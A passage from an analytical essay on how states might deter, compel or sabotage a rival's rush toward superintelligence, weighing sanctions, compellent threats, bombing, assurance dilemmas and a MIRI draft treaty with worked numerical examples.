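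The exchange is good evidence that a country can win concessions by withholding something its rival can't quickly replace. It is much weaker evidence that such pressure could stop a dash for superintelligence, because neither government demanded that the other give that up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

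### Why a dash may finish before sanctions work

Successful sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' data lasted 4.4 years on average, and 3.7 years when the goal was another major policy change, but a dash could be over in months. Suppose sanctions cost the state making the dash 20 a year and end when the project does. On the earlier figures, a dash without interference is worth 50. If it takes six months, the sanctions cost only 10, and the state goes ahead. Sanctions would deter the state only if the dash took more than two and a half years, or more than five years if the state thought its rival was only as likely as not to impose them.

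Some shortages do disrupt production quickly. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it lacked rare earth magnets, less than two months after China introduced its controls. But a data centre that already has its chips and power equipment can keep running through a shortage that stops a car factory.

Even a long embargo might not deter a government that expects superintelligence to bring dominance. Losing a few percent of national income would seem minor by comparison, and the government might expect to force an end to the sanctions once it was dominant.

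The United States would need help to cut China off from advanced technology, because the supply chain for AI chips runs through Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Other countries can also weaken sanctions by helping the target. When sanctions were used to force other major policy changes, the target received outside help in 35 percent of failures and 10 percent of successes. American allies would probably be even less willing to join Chinese sanctions against an American dash, so China would have to rely on goods it controls alone.

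Hufbauer and colleagues warn that sanctions create opposition in the country imposing them when the losses fall heavily on particular groups, and the rival can hope to outlast a divided government. If the rival is rushing to finish an AI project, it may have to hold out for only a few months.

### Where economic penalties could still help

Economic pressure is most promising before a dash begins, while a country is still deciding where to buy chips and whether to accept inspections. At that stage, the pressure has years to work and the demands can be modest. The United States tried something similar with its AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025. The rule was partly meant to get countries outside the closest American alliances to adopt American technology standards and protections in exchange for chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Such conditions could also make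 it harder for a state making a dash to move its project abroad.

Companies may be easier to deter than governments. An AI developer that depends on foreign customers and private investors could lose its funding if a dangerous project led to financial restrictions. According to Hufbauer and colleagues, governments have interrupted private loans and investment much less often than aid, though later American measures against North Korea and Iran suggest that cutting off private finance can provide leverage.

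Targeted sanctions have a discouraging record of changing government policy. Drezner (2011), in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart*, finds that they avoid many of the political problems of broad embargoes, but sees no systematic evidence that they get better results from the target country. They might work better when an AI company can make the desired change itself, by cancelling a training run or admitting inspectors. But once a government pays for the project and protects the company from losses, foreign investors no longer have much influence.

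Sanctions can also show how seriously a state takes a dispute before it considers stronger measures. A government that gives up valuable trade over an AI project is more convincing than one that only protests. The rival might still conclude that the government chose sanctions because it was unwilling to do more.

Brundage's gradual approach conflicts with one of Hufbauer and colleagues' main recommendations, to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength. Gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its people. A state could reconcile the two by publishing a graduated list of penalties in advance, then immediately imposing the full penalty for each violation.

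## Forcing a rival to halt a project already under way

Sanctions take years to work, and a government may not discover a rival's rush to build advanced AI until the project is well under way. By then it is too late to deter the attempt, and the government is left with compellence, Schelling's term for making a rival change what it is already doing.

### Why stopping is harder than not starting

Most scholars expect compellence to fail more often than deterrence. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects their reasons. The threatening state has to make the first move, which makes its threat less believable. Giving in is humiliating and may invite further demands. People also tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new.

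Backing down is less humiliating if nobody can see it. Shutting down a famous project makes the retreat obvious, because the government can't claim that it never meant to start. Private companies could help to hide the retreat. If an American laboratory postpones a training run and blames a shortage of chips, the president doesn't have to admit that China forced the decision. China would then need its own evidence that the run had stopped, and the laboratory's competitors might use the delay to overtake it.

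A project becomes harder to stop as the rival invests in it and it advances. In the earlier example, a dash has a 60 percent chance of success, a prize worth 100 and a cost of 10, so it is worth 50 at the outset. If the state thinks punishment is half likely, the punishment must have a severity above 100 to deter it. Suppose the state has since spent 8 of the 10, and its chance of success has risen to 80 percent. Carrying on is now worth 78, so the punishment must have a severity above 156. Denial also becomes harder. Sabotage had to remove 83 percent of the chance of success at the outset, but it now has to remove 97.5 percent, because the state would save only 2 by stopping.

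A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres may go bankrupt if it has to close them, so it will lobby its government to resist. The threatening state could weaken this opposition by demanding only that the company stop developing stronger models, which would let it keep earning money from existing ones.

Schelling thought a compellent threat needed a deadline, but Sechser finds that governments rarely set an explicit one because they like to keep their options open. With AI projects, both long and short deadlines are risky. If China gives the United States 60 days to stop a project that needs only 40 more, the company has a reason to hurry. If China allows three days, the White House may not have time to find out what the company is doing, establish its legal authority to intervene, and get the order carried out. China could set separate deadlines, with a few days to suspend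 the largest training run and several weeks to admit inspectors.

The rival may also doubt that the demands will ever end. With AI, they might grow even if the threatening state sincerely intends to demand nothing more, because a limit on computing power has to keep falling as algorithms improve to have the same effect. A Chinese government that agreed to close its largest data centre could expect a demand to close smaller ones later.

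### What would count as a halt

"Stop building superintelligence" is too vague to obey or to check. One of the most detailed attempts at a definition comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. It limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

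- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are prohibited.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

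A limit on training would not be enough to stop an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors, because existing models could find better algorithms without any single large training run. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence. Inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which would probably be much less reliable than counting chips.

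To check the limits on training, the countries in the agreement would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip does a million billion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit, while 10,000 would need little more than a day. An inspector who visits a large data centre once a month could therefore miss a prohibited run. The draft gives inspectors continuous physical access at first.

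A state that makes its demand in the middle of a crisis would have none of this in place. It could ask for something easier to see, such as cutting the power to a particular data centre. Satellites might confirm that the building had cooled, but the company could have copied its model to another site beforehand.

### How often compellent threats have worked

Sechser built a dataset of 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 cases (41 percent). The dataset excludes wartime threats and threats against rebels or terrorists. It also excludes demands to cancel a policy that has not yet taken effect, so a warning against a training run that a government had approved but not begun would count as deterrence and be left out.

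The success rate varied with the circumstances.

| Circumstance | Full compliance if true | Full compliance if not |
|---|---|---|
| The threatening state mobilised or displayed its forces | 50% of 162 cases | 12.5% of 48 |
| It spent more on its military than the target | 36% of 163 | 60% of 47 |
| It had a nuclear advantage | 18% of 33 | 46% of 177 |
| It was a democracy | 40% of 65 | 42% of 145 |

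The first row suggests that words alone seldom work. Mobilising may persuade the target that the threat is serious, though governments may also be more likely to mobilise when they already intend to carry out the threat. A state that wanted to stop a foreign AI project would probably have to do something visible and expensive, which would make it harder for its rival to back down quietly.

Surprisingly, weaker states did better with threats than stronger ones. Sechser suggests that a powerful opponent gives the target more reason to protect its reputation, since it may face that opponent again. Another possibility is that weak states make threats only when they are likely to win.

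These figures can't show how much harder compellence is than deterrence, because successful deterrent threats are often impossible to identify. The attack never comes, and nobody can prove that anyone was planning it. The figures also provide little evidence about disputes between major powers, since only 20 of the 242 pairs of countries consisted of two major powers. There are more pairs than the 210 cases because some cases had several threatening states.

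### Whether nuclear weapons help

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used the same dataset with a stricter definition of success. A threat succeeded only if the target met every demand without the threatening state using force. By that standard, states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent. After accounting for conventional power, the stakes and other factors, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and nuclear weapons gave no measurable advantage even against countries without them.

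Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing things. They can destroy a disputed city but can't capture it intact, and using them would bring a severe international backlash. The threatening state also rarely has enough at stake to accept such consequences. In 1979, for example, American nuclear weapons did not help free the hostages in Tehran.

Matthew Kroenig (2013) argued that the data behind these findings must be faulty, since almost nothing in them predicted success except a show of force. Some versions of the analysis even suggested that military weakness helps. Kroenig's own study, which used a different dataset, had reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win a crisis, because it would suffer less in a nuclear war and so could take greater risks.

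Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85 percent of the observations in the dataset Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. The dataset also counts victories won by force, such as in 1991, when the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait after Iraq had rejected its ultimatum. This is a strong reply on the question of whether a threat can replace an attack, but it leaves some problems with their own result. Kyle Beardsley points out in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020) that stronger states may demand more, which would lower their success rate even if their weapons helped. He adds that failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none.

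Neither dataset consists mainly of nuclear threats. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state combined a demand for change with an open or implied threat to use nuclear weapons. They judged three successful: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis, in which both sides got some of what they wanted. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) objects more broadly to this kind of counting, on the grounds that crises depend on particular people and miscalculations and so are not interchangeable data points.

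Downes and Glaser expect nuclear threats to work when they shock a target that hadn't considered nuclear weapons when it entered the dispute, or when they reveal that the threatening state cares more than its opponent realised. China might fit the second case if it couldn't stop an American superintelligence project with conventional weapons and believed that the superintelligence would end China's independence. But Downes and Glaser note that states that stay in a dispute until it reaches this point tend to be about equally committed. American leaders who had refused every earlier demand would probably care a great deal too.

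### What coercive bombing achieved

If threats fail, a state can start attacking and offer to stop once its rival gives in. The main study of this is Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), which examines the use of air power to make governments give up their aims. In a later article for the US Air Force's Air University, Pape put the number of cases at 40, from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991.

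Pape distinguishes four strategies. Punishment hurts civilians until their government gives in. Risk does the same gradually, so that the government fears worse to come. Decapitation attacks leaders and their communications. Denial attacks the forces and supplies the enemy needs for its military plan. Pape concludes that only denial works, because a government that no longer expects to win can save lives and money by conceding early. Governments can endure much civilian suffering when they still expect to get what they want.

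By this reasoning, a state that wanted to stop a rival's AI project should attack the project's chips and power supply, not the rival's cities or leaders. The rival would also have to conclude from the damage that rebuilding was hopeless. If the laboratory had saved copies of its model and could rent computers elsewhere, its government might continue the project, as it might after an attack on a city.

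Critics have questioned both the categories and the conclusion. War on the Rocks reports that scholars often found the four strategies too mechanistic. In practice, one air campaign can pursue several at once. Air University's *Bombing to Win*, an essay that shares the book's title, argues that denial failed as coercion in the Second World War because Germany and Japan surrendered only after decisive defeats. It also argues that denial worked only sometimes in Korea and Vietnam.

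The book is still useful evidence against trying to stop a project by hurting people who have no part in it. But none of the countries in its main case studies (Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq) could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American or Chinese leader who planned to wear down the other country's AI industry with several weeks of bombing would have to expect retaliation on the first day.

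### Why a rival may defy a threat it believes

A government can believe a threat completely and still refuse to comply if it expects to suffer whether or not it complies. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), by Brown University political scientist Reid Pauly, argues that the steps a state takes to make its threat more believable can make its promise not to punish a compliant rival less believable. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. For example, moving bombers within range shows that the state is ready to attack, but may also suggest that it has already decided to.

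The example of the half-finished dash shows how much this matters. Carrying on is worth 78 to the state. Let *q* be the chance of punishment if it carries on, *u* the chance of punishment if it stops, and *S* the severity. The state stops only if

(*q* − *u*)*S* > 78

If the threatened state sees a 50 percent chance of punishment for continuing (*q*) and no chance after stopping (*u*), the severity must exceed 156. If *u* is 25 percent instead, the figure doubles to 312. If *q* and *u* are equal, no threat is severe enough. If the threatening state sends bombers, and this raises *q* from 50 to 80 percent but also raises *u* from zero to 40 percent, the threat becomes more believable but less effective, because the required severity rises from 156 to 195.

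*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, gives three reasons why a target may fear punishment after it complies, and a remedy for each.

- *Several demands share one punishment.* South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up nuclear weapons in the 1980s, because sanctions over apartheid would have continued anyway. The remedy is to tie each demand to its own penalty. If Washington used chip controls to stop a Chinese training run, it would have to say which controls it would lift in return, even if disputes over Taiwan and trade continued.
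- *Someone else can carry out the punishment.* A president may promise to lift sanctions while Congress or an ally wants to keep them. The remedy is to bring these possible spoilers into the deal or keep them from interfering.
- *Complying reveals something new.* If China admitted that it had a secret data centre, the United States might wonder what else it was hiding and demand more. The remedy is for the threatening state to show what it already knows.

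Privately sharing intelligence helped persuade Libya to give up its nuclear programme in 2003. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion, the intelligence that American and British officials shared about the programme persuaded Muammar Gaddafi that confessing would not make things worse. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him, which could make other governments more reluctant to disarm under pressure.

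A threatening state will find it harder to share what it knows with AI if it learned about the data centre by hacking the centre's computers, because the proof could expose the hack.

A target that sees no way to escape punishment may also attack. In 1941 the United States restricted oil exports to Japan, which got about 80 percent of its oil from America. When Japan offered concessions in late August, President Roosevelt added two more conditions. In November Japan's ambassador was prepared to comply, but Roosevelt made ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war. Pauly doesn't claim that this fully explains the decision, given how militaristic Japan's government was. But a government that used chip controls to stop a rival's project and then kept adding demands could run the same risk.

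### The demand that Iran stop enriching uranium

Iran's nuclear programme is probably the closest precedent for ordering a country to stop work on a technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2003, with American troops next door in Iraq, Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons without receiving any assurance. *When Do Threats Work?* describes this as a partial concession, because Iran moved some work underground and into activities it could more easily deny. In 2006 the UN Security Council gave Iran a month to suspend uranium enrichment. Iran kept enriching, and the Council imposed sanctions.

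Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, but did not have to end it. By then the Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and Israel had decided against bombing for the time being. Pauly emphasises that Iran began serious talks after the Israeli threat had faded, which is hard to explain if only the strength of the threat matters. Others attribute the deal more to the benefits Iran received and to new leaders in both countries.

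The assurances did not last. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and brought back its sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In 2025 the Trump administration demanded that Iran end all enrichment. Israel attacked Iran while talks were still under way, and American aircraft then bombed its enrichment sites. A Chinese government facing a similar demand over AI would have good reason to worry that the next American president would abandon the deal.

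### How a leading state could make its promises believable

Unlike most demands, a demand to halt an AI project may also leave a rival that complies too far behind to catch up, if the state making the demand is developing advanced AI itself. The rival then needs an assurance that the leading state won't use its superintelligence against it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could give such an assurance. It uses the term "trampling" for the danger that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. The paper is mainly concerned with preventing a frightened rival from attacking the United States, but the same promises would matter to a rival that Washington had ordered to halt its project.

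They consider four kinds of cost that could make a promise more believable.

| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Paying researchers to make AI models follow written rules that include respect for sovereignty |
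| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Placing AI chips in a foreign country that can seize them if the United States attacks |

Sunk and installment costs can show that a country is serious about a threat, but they do little to make a promise of restraint credible. Suppose a rival's attack would do 200 units of damage to the United States, and spending 20 on a signal would prevent it. A peaceful government would spend the 20, but so would an aggressive one that expected to gain 500 by dominating its rivals later, because it would have even more reason to avoid an early war. The rival therefore learns almost nothing from the spending about which kind of government it faces.

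Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they penalize breaking the promise. Breaking a public pledge would do some damage to a president's reputation, but American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country gained from it. A state with a decisive advantage might also stop caring what other countries thought. Patell and Guest propose strengthening the pledge by requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike.

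Chips held abroad would be a more concrete guarantee. American companies could use them remotely, so the United States could leave them there indefinitely without losing their benefit. The arrangement works only if the United States would lose more by forfeiting the chips than it would gain from domination. In the example, it would have to put chips worth more than 500 to it at risk. A superintelligence might make today's chips nearly worthless, or help the United States take them back by force. The host country could counter the use of force by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began.

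All four kinds of cost face what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Theories of signalling usually assume that a state's character, or "type", stays the same. But a president who sincerely promises restraint may leave office before the AI project finishes, or may change their mind once domination becomes possible. A rival therefore has reason to doubt even a sincere promise. Regular talks can help by giving the rival fresh evidence of what American leaders intend.

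More speculatively, the United States could try to make trampling impossible by building AI systems that refuse to design weapons for a first strike, even when their operators ask. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably, and a rival would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret system without the restriction. Even an AI that obeyed the rule might help build a successor without it.

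Patell and Guest conclude that full reassurance would be very difficult if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage. Partial reassurance may be enough if the rival is less sure. In the earlier example of a war threat, Chinese leaders saw a 15 percent chance of subjugation and an expected loss of 150, assuming a 50 percent chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage against China. If American assurances lowered that 50 percent to 20 percent, the overall chance of subjugation would fall to 6 percent and the expected loss to 60.

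### Coercion compared with agreement

A state that discovers a rival rushing ahead with an AI project can also accept the project or negotiate. Even dangerous projects have been accepted before, as when the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, while it alone had the bomb. Coercion appeals to governments because they can begin at once and without anyone's consent. Negotiation takes longer, but it can offer the rival a halt on both sides, which threats alone can't.

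In the example, suppose China values stopping at −30 if the United States carries on. A punishment that China thinks is 50% likely must then have a severity above 216 to make it stop. If both countries stop and China values that at zero, the threshold falls to 156. If China values a shared halt at 20, because it also fears losing control of a superintelligence, the threshold falls to 116. A state can therefore gain as much leverage by pausing its own project as by making a considerably harsher threat, provided its rival can verify the pause.

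The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create such a shared halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition and set the limits together, and each would have its own means of checking the other. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Even a joint pause might gain only a couple of years if other countries carried on.

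The treaty would still need coercion. Countries that refused to join could face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt a project that came too close to superintelligence. Article XII allows such protective action but requires it to stop once the danger is removed. A state would therefore know that shutting down its project would end the attack, which is the kind of assurance Pauly recommends. It would also know, before anyone threatened it, which activities are forbidden.

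The assurance that the attack will end depends on who decides that the danger is over. If the attacking state decides alone, its target may expect the attack to continue under some pretext. If inspectors decide, the target has more reason to let them in, although they may take weeks to confirm that no copy of the project survives elsewhere. A disagreement between the United States and China would be even harder to settle, because the coalition's enforcement depends on both of them.

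Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. Washington and Beijing could use the channel for AI talks that Trump and Xi ordered in May 2026 to take smaller steps, such as agreeing on what a suspended training run would look like to an outside observer. Either government could also use it to demand a halt privately. Each would still have to believe the other's assurances, which became harder in November 2026, when Beijing accused Washington of violating the leaders' understandings by imposing new limits on rented compute.

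## How a state deters attacks on its own AI project

If the United States threatens to sabotage a Chinese AI project, China can threaten to retaliate, or protect the project so well that sabotage would probably fail. Wildeford and Delaney argue that either response could deter the United States, making its original threat much less effective. In the earlier example, a dash is worth 50 without interference, and −4 if sabotage is certain and cuts its chance of success by 90 percent. If China believes its own threats have reduced the chance of such sabotage to one in two, the dash is worth 23.

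A government may want to deter attacks even if it has no plan to dash, because ordinary businesses rely on the same data centres that a dash would use. But any measure that protects an ordinary AI industry from foreign attack also protects a dash.

### Mueller's three approaches

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups a state's options into three approaches. The attacks he considers include missile strikes on data centres, chip factories and power stations, corrupting a model, and assassinating researchers.

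| Approach | How it prevents an attack | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Makes the attack likely to fail, or destroys the attacker's weapons first | Heavy spending in advance, and slower AI research | The attacker can pick whichever weak point remains |
| Threaten and respond | Makes the attack cost more than it gains | Little extra for a state with strong forces, until it has to retaliate | The attacker may doubt the threat or expect to stay hidden |
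| Reassure and reward | Makes leaving the project alone more attractive | Shared technology, openness or freedom of action | The rival may doubt that good intentions will last |

Protection that is already in place, such as a company's copy of its model at a second site, deters attacks without relying on a promise of future action. But each target needs its own kind of protection, since concrete that stops a missile doesn't prevent hacking or bribery. Duplicate sites and strict security also slow the work down. States that expect to gain the most from finishing first will resent this delay the most, so they may protect their projects least.

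Preemption is a strike on the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. Between the United States and China, this could start the war that the defender hoped to avoid.

### Why protection may not stop cheap attacks

An attacker that loses almost nothing by failing may as well try, even if it will probably fail. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would cost very little, unlike almost everything in conventional warfare.

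Suppose that stopping the project is worth 50 to the attacker. A missile strike that costs 20 is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40 percent, so a good defence can deter it. An intrusion that costs 0.1 is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.2 percent. The attacker can also keep trying. If each intrusion has an independent 2 percent chance of success, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds, at a total cost of at most 5.

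A failed attempt can also expose a secret tool, but AI is making such tools easier to replace.

Protection is still useful because it allows a modest punishment to deter an intruder. Suppose the defender has a one-in-ten chance of catching and punishing the intruder. If the project is poorly guarded and an intrusion has an even chance of success, the punishment must have a severity above 249 to deter it. If better security cuts the chance of success to 2 percent, a severity above 9 is enough.

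### Making a threat of retaliation believable

A defender can punish an invading army on the battlefield, where its soldiers are at risk. Because a hacker risks very little, the defender has to retaliate against the hacker's country instead. The United States already pays for forces that could do this, so threatening retaliation can look cheaper than protecting every data centre.

Mueller expects American and Chinese nuclear weapons to discourage large attacks, because crippling either country's AI industry with missiles would take far more than a few small strikes. Below some level of damage, an attacker has little reason to fear a nuclear response, but even the defender may not know where that level is until someone attacks.

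A state can make its threat of retaliation more believable by placing data centres near civilians, so that a strike on them would be more likely to escalate. Delaney's IAPS assessment instead advises building far from cities, which would make an attacker less afraid to order a strike.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because the attacks were part of a wider conflict, they are weak evidence of how states would respond to a dash, but they do suggest that a government should plan for attacks on its AI industry in wars over other matters, such as Taiwan.

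### Why retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind

A state can threaten to answer sabotage by sabotaging the attacker's AI industry in return. This looks proportionate, and an attacker may find it easier to believe than a threat to escalate. But a state that is losing the race might welcome the exchange, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of AI capacity and an attack destroys half of them. The attacker gains 1 for each unit by which the leader's advantage shrinks, and loses 0.5 for each unit of its own capacity that the leader destroys in retaliation.

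| Attacker's capacity | What the leader destroys | Leader's advantage | Attacker's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Half | Falls from 60 to 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| 40 | All | Falls from 60 to 50 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| 5 | All | Falls from 95 to 50 | 45 − 2.5 = 42.5 |

In the first row, both states lose half their capacity, and the attacker is better off. If the leader had the means, it could deter a strong competitor by threatening to destroy that competitor's whole AI industry. Even that threat isn't enough to deter a country with little AI, such as Russia. Mueller concludes that a defender would probably have to threaten more than damage to the attacker's AI sector.

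The trailing state can make better use of the same threat. If the leader destroys half of the trailing state's 40 units and loses half of its own 100 in return, its lead falls from 60 units to 30.

These results depend on how much the attacker needs its own AI. If each unit were worth 2 to it instead of 0.5, perhaps because its banks and factories relied on AI, the exchange in the first row would leave it 10 worse off. Retaliation in kind may therefore become more effective as AI spreads through the economy. Sabotage could also leave the attacker facing a stronger competitor. IAPS expects that the US government would take a more active role if China attacked American projects, so China might damage a private company's project and then face one backed by the government.

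Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In a single round, both sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring more growth. A threat to retaliate later has no effect when there is only one round, and a race that one side could win permanently may be close to a single-round game. When Root adds the accumulating dangers of misuse, proliferation and AI that doesn't share human aims, conditions for cooperation can appear.

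### When the defender cannot prove who attacked

A state can't punish an attacker it can't identify. No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, because American sensors would trace the attack and few countries are able to carry one out. Theft, sabotage and assassination are easier to hide. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, which would limit what the attacker gains from staying anonymous.

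According to *AI Security Priorities*, the US government can generally trace major cyber operations, often to a specific group, but has more trouble proving publicly who was responsible. A president could still retaliate secretly based on classified evidence. Sanctions are harder because allies may want to see the evidence before they give up trade.

AI could make attacks harder to trace. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that an attacker's AI might imitate another country's coding style and methods, or that a swarm of AI agents might attack without any clear operator. False blame would weaken deterrence even if the defender still caught most attackers. Suppose a covert attack would be worth 20 to the attacker, and the defender threatens a punishment of 60. An attacker that sees a 60 percent chance of punishment faces an expected punishment of 36, which is more than the gain, so it holds back.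 But if it also sees a 30 percent chance of being punished for somebody else's attack when it does nothing, attacking adds only 30 percentage points to its risk. That raises its expected punishment by 18, which is less than the gain, so attacking becomes worthwhile.

### The proposed American policy

American AI companies own assets that foreign governments want to steal or damage, but Washington has not clearly committed to how it would respond. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, recommends a national strategy to deter theft, sabotage and coercion through economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. The government would also work out how strongly to respond to each of the following acts: stealing a model's weights, sabotaging infrastructure, attacking suppliers and coercing employees.

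The strategy would pair a detailed, mostly classified policy to guide American agencies with a shorter public statement that leaves the exact responses open. Without a statement, the United States might still retaliate after an attack, risking escalation without having had the chance to deter it. But a statement that names certain AI assets as strategic could show a rival which ones are valuable and poorly defended.

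Experts at a workshop of 14 people rated this the most important of 68 possible projects, narrowly ahead of sharing intelligence with AI companies. They also disagreed more about its importance than about the average project's. It scored 0.18 on cost-effectiveness, compared with 2.29 for a public library of security guidance, partly because coordinating several government departments would take so much effort. The ratings show that some specialists want such a policy, but they are not evidence that sanctions would deter China.

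Sanctions work better against a rival that steals models year after year than against one that makes a short sprint in AI development, because they take time to do damage. But Washington can't use the chip controls already in force as a new threat.

### Making an attack look unnecessary

A rival compares attacking with what it expects to happen if it waits. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941. If Beijing welcomed American leadership in AI, the United States would have no Chinese attack to deter. Mueller admits that Beijing is a long way from welcoming it, and expects reassurance to work better with other countries for now.

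Possible reassurances include joint projects between American and Chinese companies and openness about what each country is building. Even a group of allies that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little if it expected the allies to restrain Washington. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. For example, a country that receives chips every month has a continuing reason for restraint, which it would not have after receiving a single large shipment. But shared technology can also make the recipient better at attacking.

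Patell and Guest add that promises of restraint may not have to last forever, because if China expects to catch up within a few years, it needs to trust the United States only until then. The promises would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It found that the analysts treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, so a pledge that bound only the Pentagon might not reassure them.

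### When an attack would appeal to leaders

How much a state should spend on any of this depends on how likely an attack is. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion. Their framework has four variables:

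- What kind of shift in power leaders expect.
- How well an attack would work.
- How much it would cost.
- Whether leaders think they will have to fight the rival, or submit to its demands, if they wait.

*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes a description of leaders who might "roll the iron dice". These leaders believe that AGI will shift power decisively and permanently, leaving them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force can prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

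A state would struggle to find an attack that stops a rival's AI project without starting a war. A quiet cyberattack is unlikely to start a general war, but it is also unlikely to stop a well-funded project for long. A missile barrage might stop the project, but a rival that considers superintelligence decisive would have strong reason to fight back. The attacker's leaders would also have to be sure enough about a technology nobody has seen to risk their country over it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss the danger as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely.

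An intelligence recursion could lead a state to hold these beliefs at the same time. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Clark argues that slow adoption gives other countries time to catch up, while rapid self-improvement might not. He also warns that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, but AI companies have good reason to make such claims to investors.

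China might also prefer to let the United States go first. Mueller describes a strategy in which China steals and copies American research, then puts it to use more effectively. Sabotage would destroy the work that China hoped to copy.

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to protect an AGI monopoly it already has than to prevent another state from gaining one. If the United States built AGI first, China might therefore face its greatest danger of American sabotage afterward, when the United States would have a monopoly to protect and perhaps new ways to attack.

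### Whether to protect a project or leave it vulnerable

MAIM requires states to leave their AI projects open to sabotage. Mueller points out that a state can't maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

The argument for vulnerability is that a rival that can still stop a project next month has less reason to attack it today. According to the reply defending MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, governments should preserve this vulnerability even if technology starts to remove it. For example, states could agree to keep their chips together even if training no longer needed enormous data centres.

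Protecting a project can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. If sabotage has a 60 percent chance of stopping a project this year, but only a 10 percent chance once the company has moved its chips underground, a rival that would have preferred to wait has a reason to strike before the move is complete. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe, applied to a construction schedule instead of a growing army.

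The argument for protection is that an unprotected project tempts anyone who can reach it to attack, including a government that has misjudged the project's purpose. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative to MAIM, in which the United States commits to massive retaliation, hardens its projects and hides their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would also leave open the possibility of a decisive American victory, which China would fear.

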